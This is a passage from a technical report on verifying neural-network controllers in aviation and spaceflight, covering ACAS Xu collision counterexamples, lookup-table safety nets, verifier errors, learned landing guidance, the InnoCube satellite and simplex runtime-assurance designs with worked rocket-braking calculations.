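In a second case, the ownship turns as soon as the intruder comes within range, but it is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range, which would probably mean retraining the networks. In a third, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's bearing passes from −180 to +180 degrees. The two angles describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

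Simulation rarely finds such cases. When Bak and Tran simulated random encounters at equal altitude, they found an average of 17 collisions per 1.5 million encounters. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, they found about one per 21 million, and none with an ownship faster than 343 feet per second. The backward search found a collision with an ownship flying at 964 feet per second. Developers had originally tested the system on 1.5 million simulated encounters and measured whether it reduced the overall risk of collision. The system can reduce that risk and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

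The method also proved in 32 minutes that no path leads to a collision for an ownship flying between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. But this proof covers only the version with rounding, and it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that the analysis could be extended to continuous time. The counterexamples do not have this weakness, because each is a specific flight that anyone can replay.

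The result also depends heavily on the operating conditions. With the speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second, the method proved the rounded system safe in about a minute, so anyone who had studied only those speeds would have concluded that the networks worked.

Some verifiers can prove closed-loop properties directly if engineers build the vehicle's equations of motion into the network. One set of checks in the 2026 competition does this for nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Another uses a small network that approximates the motion of a quadcopter, so the proof applies to the real quadcopter only as far as the approximation is accurate.

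### Safety nets

If a network disagrees with the lookup table at some grid points, engineers can store the table's answers for those points and use them instead of the network's. This combination is called a safety net. It only corrects errors that engineers have already found, unlike a backup controller, which takes over when a flight becomes dangerous.

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, built safety nets for two simplified, open-source systems modelled on early ACAS X prototypes: HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. They trained the networks on the complete tables, without holding back the usual test data, because the networks only have to reproduce a known, finite list of answers. They then ran every network at every grid point and stored the correct advisory wherever the network was wrong. In operation, the program rounds the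 aircraft's state to the nearest grid point and uses the stored advisory if there is one. Otherwise, it uses the network.

The result matches the table at every grid point, however inaccurate the network is, because stored corrections fix the network's errors. A less accurate network only needs more memory for the corrections.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
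| Grid points where the network is right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both totals would fit on current flight computers. Christensen and colleagues compare them with the 4 GiB that a full ACAS X table needs, and report a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. This comparison is too favourable, because the tables they compressed are much smaller than 4 GiB. HCAS has about 2.15 million grid points. Since the safety net rounds every state to a grid point, it needs only the best advisory at each point, not the scores. A plain list with one byte per grid point would take up 2.05 MiB, less than half the size of the safety net, and would give exactly the same answers. For VCAS, such a list would need about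 35 MiB. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format for the corrections would shrink the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB, making it smaller than the plain list. This would not work for HCAS, because its networks alone are larger than its plain list.

The method could still be worthwhile for the real ACAS Xu. HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, whereas the standard covers speeds up to 600 knots, about 1,000 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of a full table would have about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. At one byte per state, an uncompressed list would need more than a gigabyte per part, so compression would matter. They expect a safety net for the full system to be much larger than theirs, and nobody knows yet whether it would fit.

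The guarantee also applies only at the grid points. The original tables interpolate between neighbouring points, while the safety net rounds to the nearest one, so the two can give different advisories between grid points. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier safety net, from 2021, that avoided this problem. Its developers divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to prove that the network's possible advisories in each box were consistent with the table's. Where the proof failed, they stored the table's entries. But they covered only aircraft at the same altitude, flying at one fixed pair of speeds.

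The safety net can be no safer than the table it copies. Bak and Tran analysed the networks, not the table, so it is unclear which of the collisions they found would have been avoided by the table. A table with the same range might well have failed too in the case where the intruder came into range too late. Engineers would still need a closed-loop analysis of the combined system. The rounding should help, since Bak and Tran's method also depends on a finite number of inputs.

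### Does this work for larger networks?

Success with networks of 300 neurons may not carry over to modern ones, which are far larger. Levy and Perl argue that exact verification becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. They favour a statistical method that estimates how often random disturbances change a network's answer. On the ACAS Xu networks, its estimates were within 1 percent of the exact values and took under 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours.

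The difficulty of checking a network depends on its size, how much of the input space the property covers, and how many neurons can switch on or off within that region. The 2026 competition included a network with 138 million parameters, which makes the limit of a few thousand neurons look out of date, but its checks covered small changes to individual images, some to a single pixel. An ACAS Xu property covers a wide range of encounters. The best tools can still fail on much smaller image networks. For one set of checks, the organizers started with six networks trained to be robust and easy to verify. α,β-CROWN failed to finish about 3,000 of 60,000 checks on them within 1,000 seconds each.

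For flight control, the number of inputs may matter more than the number of neurons. Bak and Tran's method runs the networks without analysing their internals, so it works for a network of any size or type. But the grid grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method is feasible for ACAS Xu's handful of measurements and infeasible for a network that reads camera images. Many controllers have few inputs, and their designers can choose to keep the networks small.

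The statistical method scales better but provides weaker evidence. It assumes that certain scores follow a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical transformation, and calculates the chance of failure from the curve's tail. Estimating a failure rate of one in a billion this way requires extrapolating far beyond the sampled scores. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bell-curve assumption does not always hold.

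### Errors in the verifiers

Most verifiers calculate with rounded numbers, so they can be unsound, meaning that they can declare a false property proved. Reluplex measured its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations from the originals if the error exceeded one in a million. Katz and colleagues wrote that this increased their confidence in the results but did not guarantee soundness.

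Errors were common in the 2026 competition, where eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect or that lacked a required counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer, NeuralSAT had 94, Agate had 955 and Vibecheck had none. Some errors had causes other than rounding. Agate's developer, for example, blamed a last-minute bug for its invalid counterexamples. The scoring discourages guessing, since a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150.

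False alarms do the least harm, because anyone can run the network on the supposed counterexample and see whether the output violates the property. A false proof is more dangerous because there is no single input to check, so the error can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. The competition therefore includes networks for which the organizers know the right answer in advance, and others with counterexamples hidden where the usual searches are unlikely to find them.

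Even a perfect verifier usually doesn't account for rounding in the program on the aircraft, a gap it shares with the theorems about convex solvers. Near a boundary, a tiny rounding difference can change the advisory. Ladner and colleagues faced this problem when judging counterexamples. In earlier years, the rules allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another correctly refuted a slightly relaxed version of it. Now a counterexample counts only if it satisfies the conditions with no tolerance when the organizers run the network on a fixed software version. The organizers concede that this makes borderline results reproducible but doesn't settle which is right.

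Engineers can reduce these risks by using more than one verifier and by proving a slightly stricter property than they need, so that small rounding errors do not matter. Some tools also account for rounding in their own calculations, as PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor. The most thorough solution is for a verifier to produce a mathematical certificate, which is a proof that a much simpler program can check. Researchers have built verifiers that do this, and the competition's organizers hope eventually to require these proofs.

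A safety net depends less on verifiers because its developers run the network at every grid point and check its output. But that check is valid only for the arithmetic used in those runs. Christensen and colleagues used a workstation, so before a flight someone would have to repeat all 38.6 million runs with the arithmetic of the aircraft's computer.

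## Neural networks trained to guide landings

A neural network can replace an onboard landing planner, just as the ACAS Xu networks replace a lookup table. Rocket landing is a good test of what this replacement gains and loses, because convex optimization already solves the point-mass version of the problem with strong guarantees. Comparing a network with convex optimization is fair only when both solve the same problem, and several well-documented networks solve an easier one.

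### Imitating optimal landings

Sánchez-Sánchez and Izzo (2016), in *Real-time optimal control via Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks at the European Space Agency to imitate fuel-optimal landings on the Moon. Their simplest spacecraft is a point mass of 8 to 12 tonnes that moves in a vertical plane. It starts 500 to 2,000 metres up and no more than 200 metres to the side of the target. The engine delivers up to 44,000 newtons. The model omits the glide-slope constraint and also the minimum-thrust constraint, which lossless convexification was invented to handle.

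For each type of vehicle, the researchers computed 135,000 optimal landings with Pontryagin's maximum principle. The equations are hard to solve without a good first guess, so they began with an easier problem, minimizing the square of the thrust, and changed it step by step into minimizing fuel use. They then shifted the starting state in small steps, using each solution as the first guess for the next. They took 100 states from each landing and paired each with its optimal command, which gave 13.5 million training pairs per vehicle type.

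The networks are tiny, with five layers and about 3,400 weights for each command. Depth mattered more than size, since a five-layer network with 929 weights made smaller errors than a two-layer network with 3,585.

Small errors in each command can still add up to a missed landing, so Sánchez-Sánchez and Izzo also let the networks fly 1,000 simulated descents. They counted a landing as successful if it came within 10 metres of the target at no more than 0.7 metres per second. They then repeated the test from starting states outside the training range.

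| Spacecraft | Starting states | Successful landings | Average miss | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | Training range | 100% | 2.5 m | 0.45% |
| | Range widened by 100 m sideways, 1,000 m vertically | 88.8% | 28 m | 0.64% |
| | Range widened by 200 m sideways, 2,000 m vertically | 57.8% | 521 m | 1.31% |
| Turned by a reaction wheel | Training range | 98.3% | 2.9 m | 0.72% |
| | Range widened by 100 m sideways, 1,000 m vertically | 57.9% | 9.3 m | 1.13% |
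| | Range widened by 200 m sideways, 2,000 m vertically | 34.9% | 9.5 m | 0.86% |

For the point mass, the cost is fuel. The values in the last column stay low because they cover only successful landings. A third spacecraft, which steers by tilting its engine as a real rocket does, failed in 5 percent of landings even within the training range.

Sánchez-Sánchez and Izzo conclude that the networks avoid catastrophic failures in conditions far from nominal. This contradicts their own results, where they describe some of the point mass's flights that started outside the range as catastrophic.

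After reaching the target, the spacecraft with the reaction wheel hovered nearby and reduced its thrust as it burned propellant, although no training example showed hovering. The point mass instead swung back and forth above the target. Its best thrust angle at the target depends on the direction it came from, and a network trained to minimize squared error learns the average of the conflicting angles. Either behaviour would have been hard to predict from the training data.

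### Training on rewards or on equations

Reinforcement learning needs a simulator and a reward rather than landing trajectories that have already been solved. In *Optimality-Informed Neural Networks for Lunar Landing Trajectory Optimization*, Wang (2026) cites several lunar landing studies that use it, but objects that neither reinforcement learning nor imitation enforces the equations of motion. Neither method therefore gives a formal guarantee in states that training covered poorly.

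Wang's alternative is to train on the equations themselves. Each training step works as follows:

1. The program draws a random starting state and a random moment during the flight.
2. The network returns a flight time and, for that moment, the lander's position, velocity and mass, together with the costates (the "prices" in the maximum principle).
3. A formula from the maximum principle converts the costates into a thrust command.
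4. The program measures how badly these outputs violate the equations of motion and the conditions for an optimal flight, and adjusts the network to reduce the violations.

The network cannot violate some of the conditions at all. Let s run from 0 at the start of the flight to 1 at touchdown, and put the target at the origin. The position is then

r(s) = (1 − s)r₀ + s(1 − s)N(s)

where r₀ is the starting position and N(s) the scaled output of the network. Whatever N(s) is, the path begins at r₀ and ends at the target. A similar formula makes the final velocity zero.

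The network has 6,864 parameters and trains on a laptop in a few minutes. From six starting states, its flight times were within 1.2 seconds of a conventional solver's, and its final masses within about 10 kg. The two sets of results are not fully independent, because the solver used the network's trajectory as its first guess. Wang also ran the network from 80 random starting states, all from the training range, and found similarly small violations of the equations.

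Wang's problem is also easier than the one convex solvers handle. The network minimizes the square of the thrust plus a time penalty, rather than fuel use, and the engine has no minimum thrust. Wang did not simulate landings using the network's thrust commands, so the study has no measured landing error to compare with the imitation network's 2.5 metres. All the training flights start between 800 and 1,200 metres up, so replanning at 400 metres would take the network outside its training range.

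### Helping the solver instead of replacing it

*Improving Computational Efficiency for Powered Descent Guidance via Transformer-based Tight Constraint Prediction* (Briden, Gurga and colleagues, 2023) uses a network on the same problem that lossless convexification solves, with minimum thrust, a glide slope, and limits on tilt and speed. The network predicts the best flight time and which constraints will be tight, rather than the trajectory itself. A constraint is tight when the best plan runs exactly at its limit, as it does whenever the engine is at full thrust.

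In a convex problem, constraints that are not tight can be deleted without changing the best plan. The solver therefore gets a smaller problem with only the constraints predicted to be tight, and the program checks the resulting plan against all the original constraints. If the plan passes, it is the best plan for that flight time, because the smaller problem, as in lossless convexification, is a relaxation of the full one. A wrong prediction of the tight constraints delays the plan but does not make it unsafe. The check does not test whether the predicted flight time was the best one, though, so the plan may burn more fuel than necessary.

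Briden and colleagues trained their network on fewer than 250,000 solved problems and cut the computing time for a Mars landing from 1–8 seconds to less than half a second. When a plan fails the check, the computer must still solve the full problem, so the worst case is no faster than before. They also cite a custom solver that needs less than 5 milliseconds for a problem with about 25 time points. They argue for the network partly because engineers must verify a custom solver again after each change, but could verify a general-purpose solver once and reuse it. *Tight Constraint Prediction of Six-Degree-of-Freedom Transformer-based Powered Descent Guidance* (2025) extends the method to rockets that rotate.

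A network can also supply the first guess, or *warm start*, for sequential convex programming. *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station* (Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone, 2025) describes a test of this on 13 February 2025 with Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot 30 cm wide that flies inside the station. The Stanford project's network has about 288,000 parameters and was trained on roughly 13,000 solved trajectories. Its inputs are the start, the goal and the dimensions of an obstacle, and its output describes a smooth path. Without the network, the solver starts from a straight line.

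| Task | Straight-line start | Start from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Moving without turning | 2,096 iterations, 8.3 s | 2,357 iterations, 8.9 s |
| Turning | 634 iterations, 2.6 s | 254 iterations, 1.1 s |
| Avoiding obstacles like those in training | 4,182 iterations, 14.3 s | 2,106 iterations, 7.0 s |
| Avoiding unfamiliar obstacles | 2,855 iterations, 11.2 s | 3,065 iterations, 12.7 s |

The network roughly halved the solving time for familiar nonconvex tasks but did not help with unfamiliar ones. Most of its first guesses for unfamiliar obstacles were infeasible, and some passed through the obstacle. The solver had to repair them. Sánchez-Sánchez and Izzo's landing networks missed their targets outside their training range, whereas Astrobee was delayed by about a second and a half.

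The average costs that Banerjee and colleagues report suggest that the two starting points sometimes led to different final trajectories, although they write that the trajectories were the same in all cases. With familiar obstacles, the cost was 0.39 from the network's guess and 0.57 from a straight line, but with unfamiliar ones the network's guess led to a cost about 12 percent higher than the straight line did. One would expect this from a method that finds only local optima. The solver enforces the constraints from either starting point, but the network can influence which of several feasible paths the robot takes.

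The experiment had other protections besides the solver. The obstacles were virtual, ground operators stood by to take over, and the software could abort a flight if the robot lost track of its position. A second, identically configured Astrobee stayed docked as a spare, but the team did not need it.

### What a network guarantees on its own

Most of a solver's guarantees still hold when a network only assists it, but a network that replaces the solver has to be judged separately on each property.

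*Computing time* is its clearest advantage. Wang's network performs 13,312 arithmetic operations and 192 evaluations of a standard function, whatever the input. No convex solver described so far has such a simple bound. Wang estimates that this would take 1 to 2 milliseconds on a low-power processor. That may be optimistic, since the InnoCube satellite described below needs 38 milliseconds for a somewhat larger network, but even 38 milliseconds would be fast enough to update a landing plan many times a second.

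The greatest loss is that these networks cannot indicate when a landing is impossible. Wang's formula produces a path that ends at rest on the target even when no such landing exists. The problem would show up only as violated equations, and someone would have to add a check for them.

*Traceability* can be partly recovered. An inspector can trace the thrust limit of 44,000 newtons to the formula that enforces it in Wang's program, but no such formula ensures that the lander meets the requirement to come down within 10 metres of the target.

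Neither side is clearly better on *robustness*. A fuel-optimal plan switches abruptly between low and full thrust, so a tiny change in the measured state can switch the correct command from one to the other. The commands from Sánchez-Sánchez and Izzo's networks vary continuously, which smooths this jump slightly. These networks have fewer parameters than a single ACAS Xu network and about as many inputs, so existing verifiers could probably check how much their commands change within a given region of states.

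The evidence for *closed-loop safety* consists of simulations. The point mass landed successfully in all 1,000 runs, but that is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent, even in the same simulator with starting conditions drawn from the same range.

The *limits of validity* are easy to state as ranges of height, speed and mass, and easy to check at the start of a descent. But in the reaction wheel example, 17 in 1,000 landings failed despite starting within those limits.

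### Restoring the missing guarantees

Some limits apply only to the current command, and a program can enforce them by projection, which moves the network's output to the nearest allowed value. If the engine's minimum is 40 percent and the network commands 30, the program sends 40. Projection is harder to apply to limits on the path, such as staying above the ground, because a command that is harmless now may make a crash unavoidable ten seconds later.

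A *barrier function* turns such a limit on the future into a limit on the present command. It assigns a number B(x) to every state x. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give three conditions:

- B is zero or positive in every starting state.
- B is negative in every unsafe state.
- Wherever B is zero or positive, B′ + α(B) ≥ 0. Here B′ is the rate at which B changes as the vehicle moves, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

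Under the third condition, B can decrease while it is large but not once it reaches zero. B therefore never becomes negative, and the vehicle never enters an unsafe state.

The rocket from the beginning of this report, whose engine can slow it by at most 5 metres per second every second, net of gravity, makes a simple example. Let h be its height and v its speed of descent. At full braking it needs v²/10 metres to stop, so a suitable barrier function is the height left over:

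B = h − v²/10

Below the ground, h is negative and so is B. If the rocket brakes at a rate u, then h falls at the rate v, and v falls at the rate u, which gives

B′ = −v + vu/5

Choosing α(B) = B/10, the third condition becomes

u ≥ 5 − B/(2v)

At 1,000 metres and 50 metres per second, B is 750 and the right-hand side is −2.5, so the rocket doesn't have to brake yet. At 500 metres and the same speed, B is 250 and the rocket must brake at 2.5 or more. At 250 metres, B is zero and only full braking is allowed. A program could apply this rule to any network's commands. For example, if the network chose u = 1 at 500 metres, the program would raise it to 2.5. The rocket could then reach the ground only at zero speed, however badly the network was trained, as long as the measurements are right and the engine delivers the braking assumed in the model.

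This example works because stopping distance has a formula. There is usually no such formula for a rotating rocket in an atmosphere, so researchers train a second network to represent B, often together with the controller. They can also train a network to represent a *Lyapunov function*, which decreases along every path to the target and so proves that the vehicle settles there. But a trained B is only a candidate until someone proves that it meets the conditions. Usually, a verifier searches for a state that violates them, training continues with that state added, and this repeats until the verifier finds no more violations or time runs out.

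The proof gets harder very quickly as the number of state variables grows. A point-mass lander has seven, counting mass. If the check needs 100 grid points per variable, the whole space has 10¹⁴ points. Henzinger and colleagues point out that a single flight passes through only a tiny part of this space, so they check the conditions during operation, and only in the region the vehicle could reach in the next moments. To warn in time, the monitor must look ahead by the duration of an emergency manoeuvre plus two monitoring intervals, and it must finish each check within one interval. They demonstrated the method on a satellite rendezvous task. The method makes verification feasible but gives up the proof before flight, so the vehicle needs a safe fallback for when a warning comes.

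Other work addresses only stability near the target, where small deviations should die out. *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations* (2018) analyses this for networks that imitate optimal control, and *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability* (2022) aims to guarantee it by design. Such a local guarantee would not have prevented the misses from far outside the training range.

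Engineers can also calculate how far a network's errors could carry the vehicle. Wang does this for the gap between the path the network predicts and the path the lander would fly on the same thrust commands. If the predicted path never violates the equations of motion by more than ε, the gap after t seconds is at most

ε(e^(Lt) − 1)/L

with L = 1.044 for this lander. After 50 seconds, this is about 4.5 × 10²² times ε. Even if ε were one billionth, the bound would allow a miss of about 300 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Wang nevertheless cites the theorem as support for small landing errors.

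The fault lies in the proof technique more than in the network. The bound treats errors in position, velocity and mass as if they could all amplify one another. With fixed thrust commands, a mass error affects the velocity and a velocity error affects the position, but nothing acts in the opposite direction. Adding up the errors in that order gives, after t seconds,

mass error ≤ εt

velocity error ≤ ε(t + 0.022t²)

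position error ≤ ε(t + t²/2 + 0.0073t³)

After 50 seconds, the velocity error is at most about 105ε and the position error at most about 2,200ε. If ε is 0.001, the lander would miss its target by at most about 2.2 metres, with a velocity error of at most about 0.1 metres per second. This would be a useful guarantee if someone could prove ε is that small for every starting state and every moment, but Wang measured the violations only at sampled points. The bound also leaves out wind, engine faults and measurement errors.

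### A learned controller in orbit

Networks trained by reinforcement learning have controlled a real spacecraft, though not a lander. InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite that the University of Würzburg built with the Technical University of Berlin, was launched in January 2025. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues first tested their network on it on 30 October 2025 (*LeLaR*, 2025). The network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons. Once a second, it sends a command to three reaction wheels, which turn the satellite by spinning the opposite way.

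The team trained the network entirely in simulation and varied the satellite's properties from run to run, such as its resistance to turning, which they changed by up to 15 percent. The reward favoured pointing within about 1 degree of the target. After the first test, the team trained it further with penalties for turning too fast and for abrupt changes of command.

The simulator had left out some of the real wheels' behavior. The wheels sometimes did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after being switched on, and their speed readings could jump by more than 150 revolutions per minute. In the first test, the satellite still settled within 1 degree of its target after 114 seconds. On 17 December, the retrained network completed seven turns in a row with the same accuracy. Each turn took 44 to 96 seconds, compared with 14 to 38 in simulation.

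The satellite's conventional controller reached that accuracy in only three of seven such turns. This is weak evidence that learning works better, because engineers had hand-tuned the conventional controller for a mission that never needed accuracy better than 17 degrees. Djebko and colleagues present it as a reference rather than a direct competitor. The satellite also estimated its attitude from gyroscopes alone, so any drift in them would not show up in the reported errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control* (2025) reports successful turns even with a failed wheel, but on a ground test bench.

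A separate program called the Safety Cage ran alongside the network on InnoCube and compared the satellite's measurements with fixed limits, including 20 degrees per second for rotation and 1,500 revolutions per minute for the fastest wheels. If the satellite had exceeded a limit, the program would have switched off the active controller and stopped sending commands to the wheels until an operator reset the system. The team also limited each experiment to 15 minutes. The Safety Cage never had to intervene, so these flights did not test whether it would work.

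If its network fails, InnoCube can safely do nothing, because the solar panels on all four of its long sides produce enough power even while it tumbles. A lander 500 metres above the ground cannot, so another system has to take over and fly the landing.

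## The simplex architecture: an untrusted controller with a trusted backup

In a simplex architecture, an untrusted controller flies the vehicle only while a simpler, trusted controller could still rescue it. Seto, Sha and colleagues proposed the design in 1998 as a safe way to upgrade control software while the system is running. Three years later, Sha described it as using "simplicity to control complexity". Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace in *ASTM F3269* how the idea developed into an aviation standard.

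The architecture has four parts. The untrusted controller, which may be a neural network, normally flies the vehicle. Engineers have verified the backup controller. A monitor checks the vehicle's state, and often the next command, against a safety boundary, and a switch selects which controller's commands reach the vehicle.

The backup does not need to do the untrusted controller's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this asymmetry as fundamental. A delivery drone's backup, for example, can land the drone without delivering the parcel. Having an easier task keeps the backup simple enough to verify. It also distinguishes simplex from the scheme that Butler and Finelli doubted, in which separate teams write programs for the same task and may make the same mistakes.

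### The safety argument

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet hit the wall, but nothing can stop it in time. A monitor that waited for a violation would always be too late. It has to switch to the backup while the car is still in the recoverable set, which contains only the states from which the backup can keep the vehicle safe. This set depends on the backup, and is smaller if the backup can only brake than if it can also steer.

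If a flight begins inside the recoverable set, the vehicle stays safe on four premises:

1. From every state in the recoverable set, the backup keeps the vehicle safe.
2. The monitor hands over control before the vehicle leaves the set.
3. The monitor and the backup know the vehicle's state accurately enough.
4. Whatever makes the untrusted controller fail does not also disable the monitor, the switch or the backup.

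None of these premises concerns how the network was trained or what its parameters mean, so engineers can replace the network without repeating the safety proof, and a larger network does not make the proof harder. But the premises guarantee only that the vehicle stays safe. A delivery drone could satisfy all four and still fail to make any deliveries because it lands at the first sign of trouble on every flight.

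### When the monitor must switch

The second premise is a matter of distances and delays. The descent figures below are the author's own derivation, not a published design.

A rocket is falling at 50 metres per second. Its backup brakes at full thrust, which slows the rocket by 10 metres per second every second, net of gravity. Stopping takes 50²/(2 × 10) = 125 metres. But a monitor that switched at 125 metres would be too late if it checked the state only every 0.1 seconds. Just after a check, the untrusted controller could shut the engine down, and the rocket would then accelerate downward at about 10 m/s². By the next check,

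speed = 50 + 10 × 0.1 = 51 m/s

distance fallen = 50 × 0.1 + ½ × 10 × 0.1² = 5.05 m

distance needed to stop = 51²/(2 × 10) = 130.05 m

The monitor must therefore switch if it finds the rocket below about 135 metres. For a speed v, a checking interval τ, a worst downward acceleration a and a braking rate b, the switching height is

vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + aτ)²/(2b)

The monitor only needs an upper limit on how much harm the network could do in a tenth of a second, and doesn't have to predict what the network will do.

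Real delays and errors raise the switching height further. If the engine takes another half second to reach full thrust, and the rocket keeps accelerating downward in the meantime, the height rises to 189 metres. If the rocket may also be 5 metres lower and 1 metre per second faster than measured, with braking 10 percent weaker than expected, the monitor has to switch at 218 metres.

The objection that simplex switches too early is a serious one for rockets. A fuel-optimal landing brakes as late as possible, which at 50 metres per second means at 125 metres, so a monitor with any margin would interrupt every such landing. Engineers would have to train the network to stay away from the boundary, which would use more propellant. The lander in Blackmore and colleagues' Mars example touched down with 600 grams left, so it had little to spare for a margin.

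### NASA's machine-checked proof

At NASA's Langley Research Center, Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, proved the general safety argument in PVS, a program that checks each step of a proof. They model the vehicle's continuous motion together with the discrete act of switching, and the monitor checks its condition at least every τ seconds. The proof reduces the safety of the whole system to three statements:

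- At the start, the vehicle is safe, and either the monitor's condition holds or the backup can take over.
- While the untrusted controller flies between checks, the vehicle stays safe, and if the monitor's condition fails, the backup can still take over.
- Once the backup takes over, the vehicle stays safe for as long as the backup runs.

Once engineers prove these statements for a particular vehicle, the conclusion follows. They can leave the untrusted controller undefined, apart from physical limits such as top speed.

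One of the paper's examples is an aircraft that must stay inside a circular area. The untrusted controller may fly anywhere in an inner circle. When the aircraft enters the ring around that circle, the backup turns it to face the centre and then flies straight back. The ring must be as wide as the distance the aircraft can fly between two checks, plus the diameter of its turning circle. With a top speed of 40 metres per second, a turn rate of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) per second and one check per second, the width is 40 + 400 = 440 metres.

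In another example, a drone follows a second drone and must stay more than a distance D behind it. Here the switching condition, as printed, cannot be right. It simplifies to a gap of

D + w²/(2A) − Aτ²/2

where w is the highest possible closing speed and A is the braking rate. According to this formula, a monitor that checks less often needs less room. With w = 10 m/s, A = 5 m/s² and a check every half second, the follower needs 15 metres beyond D, but the formula gives 9.4. The PVS files may well contain a correct version, since the prover should have rejected this one. Still, somebody has to carry the condition from the proof into the aircraft's software, and a slip there would undo the proof.

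The theorem covers the first two premises. It assumes the monitor reads the true state and never fails, so engineers have to establish the other two premises separately. Slagel and colleagues say they do not address the difficulties of deploying runtime assurance on an industrial scale.

### A rocket with nowhere to wait

A rover's backup can stop the rover and leave it there. Vehicles that cannot stop may have other safe states to wait in, such as flying in circles for fixed-wing aircraft and safe orbits for spacecraft, both of which Hobbs and colleagues mention. In one of their examples, a spacecraft with limited fuel drifts around another spacecraft on an ellipse, which it can do indefinitely because the motion requires no thrust.

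A landing rocket that is short of propellant has no state in the air that it can hold indefinitely. This, too, is the author's derivation. Many rockets cannot hover, because even at minimum thrust the engine pushes up harder than gravity pulls down. Such a rocket stops only for an instant and then starts to climb. Even a rocket that can hover will fall when its propellant runs out. In the landing model described earlier, an engine with minimum thrust ρ₁ burns at least αρ₁ of propellant per second, so a rocket with propellant p can run its engine for at most p/(αρ₁) seconds. The rocket can remain at rest only on the ground, so a state in the air is recoverable only if the rocket can complete a landing from there with the propellant left.

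Braking in time is therefore not enough. Suppose the rocket is 200 metres up, falling at 50 metres per second, and has not yet lit its engine. Gravity is taken as 10 m/s², and the rocket has enough propellant left to change its speed by a total of 115 metres per second, some of which will only counteract gravity.

| Backup's plan | Speed change needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brake fully at once | 100 m/s to stop, then 55 m/s to land | Stops 75 m up, without enough propellant to land |
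| Brake evenly all the way down | 130 m/s | Runs dry 2.7 m up and hits the ground at about 9 m/s |
| Fall for 0.7 s, then brake fully | 114 m/s | Lands softly |

All three plans begin well above the 135-metre switching height, but only one lands the rocket. The backup cannot be a simple rule like "brake hard". It has to be a stored trajectory, with an ignition time and a throttle setting for every moment, that a program has already checked against all the limits. The computer can keep such a trajectory up to date as follows:

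1. Before the untrusted controller takes over, a planner computes a complete landing, and a separate program checks and stores it.
2. In each cycle, the untrusted controller proposes a command. The computer predicts the state to which this command would lead, and the planner looks for a complete landing from there.
3. If the planner finds a landing and it passes the check in time, the rocket carries out the command, and the new landing replaces the stored one.
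4. Otherwise, the rocket follows the stored landing.

Convex optimization suits this role because its solvers find a landing whenever the point-mass problem has one, so they would rarely reject a command unnecessarily. The prediction is the weak point, because a stored landing that works only in still air may fail after a gust. The check therefore has to leave room for wind and engine errors. The landing in the last row of the table has a margin of only 1 metre per second.

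The closest published idea is a monitor for cars, described in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026). The paper observes that most runtime assurance systems check for immediate dangers such as collisions. Its monitor also checks whether a command would leave enough budget to complete the mission. Executing a command that fails this check would leave a car's trip unfinished but would crash a rocket.

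### Backups that nobody has verified

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a general version of the stored plan in which neither the untrusted controller nor the backup is verified. The backup proposes a sequence of commands that begins with the untrusted controller's next command. A decision module, which combines the monitor and the switch, then tests the sequence by simulation. It accepts the sequence only if the vehicle would stay safe throughout, and would still be safe if the last command were repeated forever. For a rocket, the last command would be "engine off", given once the rocket is on the ground.

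If the decision module rejects a sequence, or cannot finish the test in time, the vehicle continues with the last sequence that passed. Safety follows by induction, because the vehicle starts with a safe sequence and the module only replaces it with another safe one. A module that rejected everything would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second one. It shows that the untrusted controller keeps control throughout if each of its commands can be followed by commands that keep the vehicle safe, the backup always finds such commands, and the module always recognizes them as safe.

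They tested the design on simulated F-16s spaced evenly around a large circle and flying toward its centre. The untrusted controller sent every aircraft straight across, which would have caused a collision. The backup consisted of the ACAS Xu networks, the early prototype that Bak and Tran later showed can cause collisions. The decision module required a separation of 1,500 feet.

| Aircraft | Diameter of circle | Closest distance with the networks alone | Closest distance with black-box simplex |
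|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90,000 ft | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 70,000 ft | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | 90,000 ft | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

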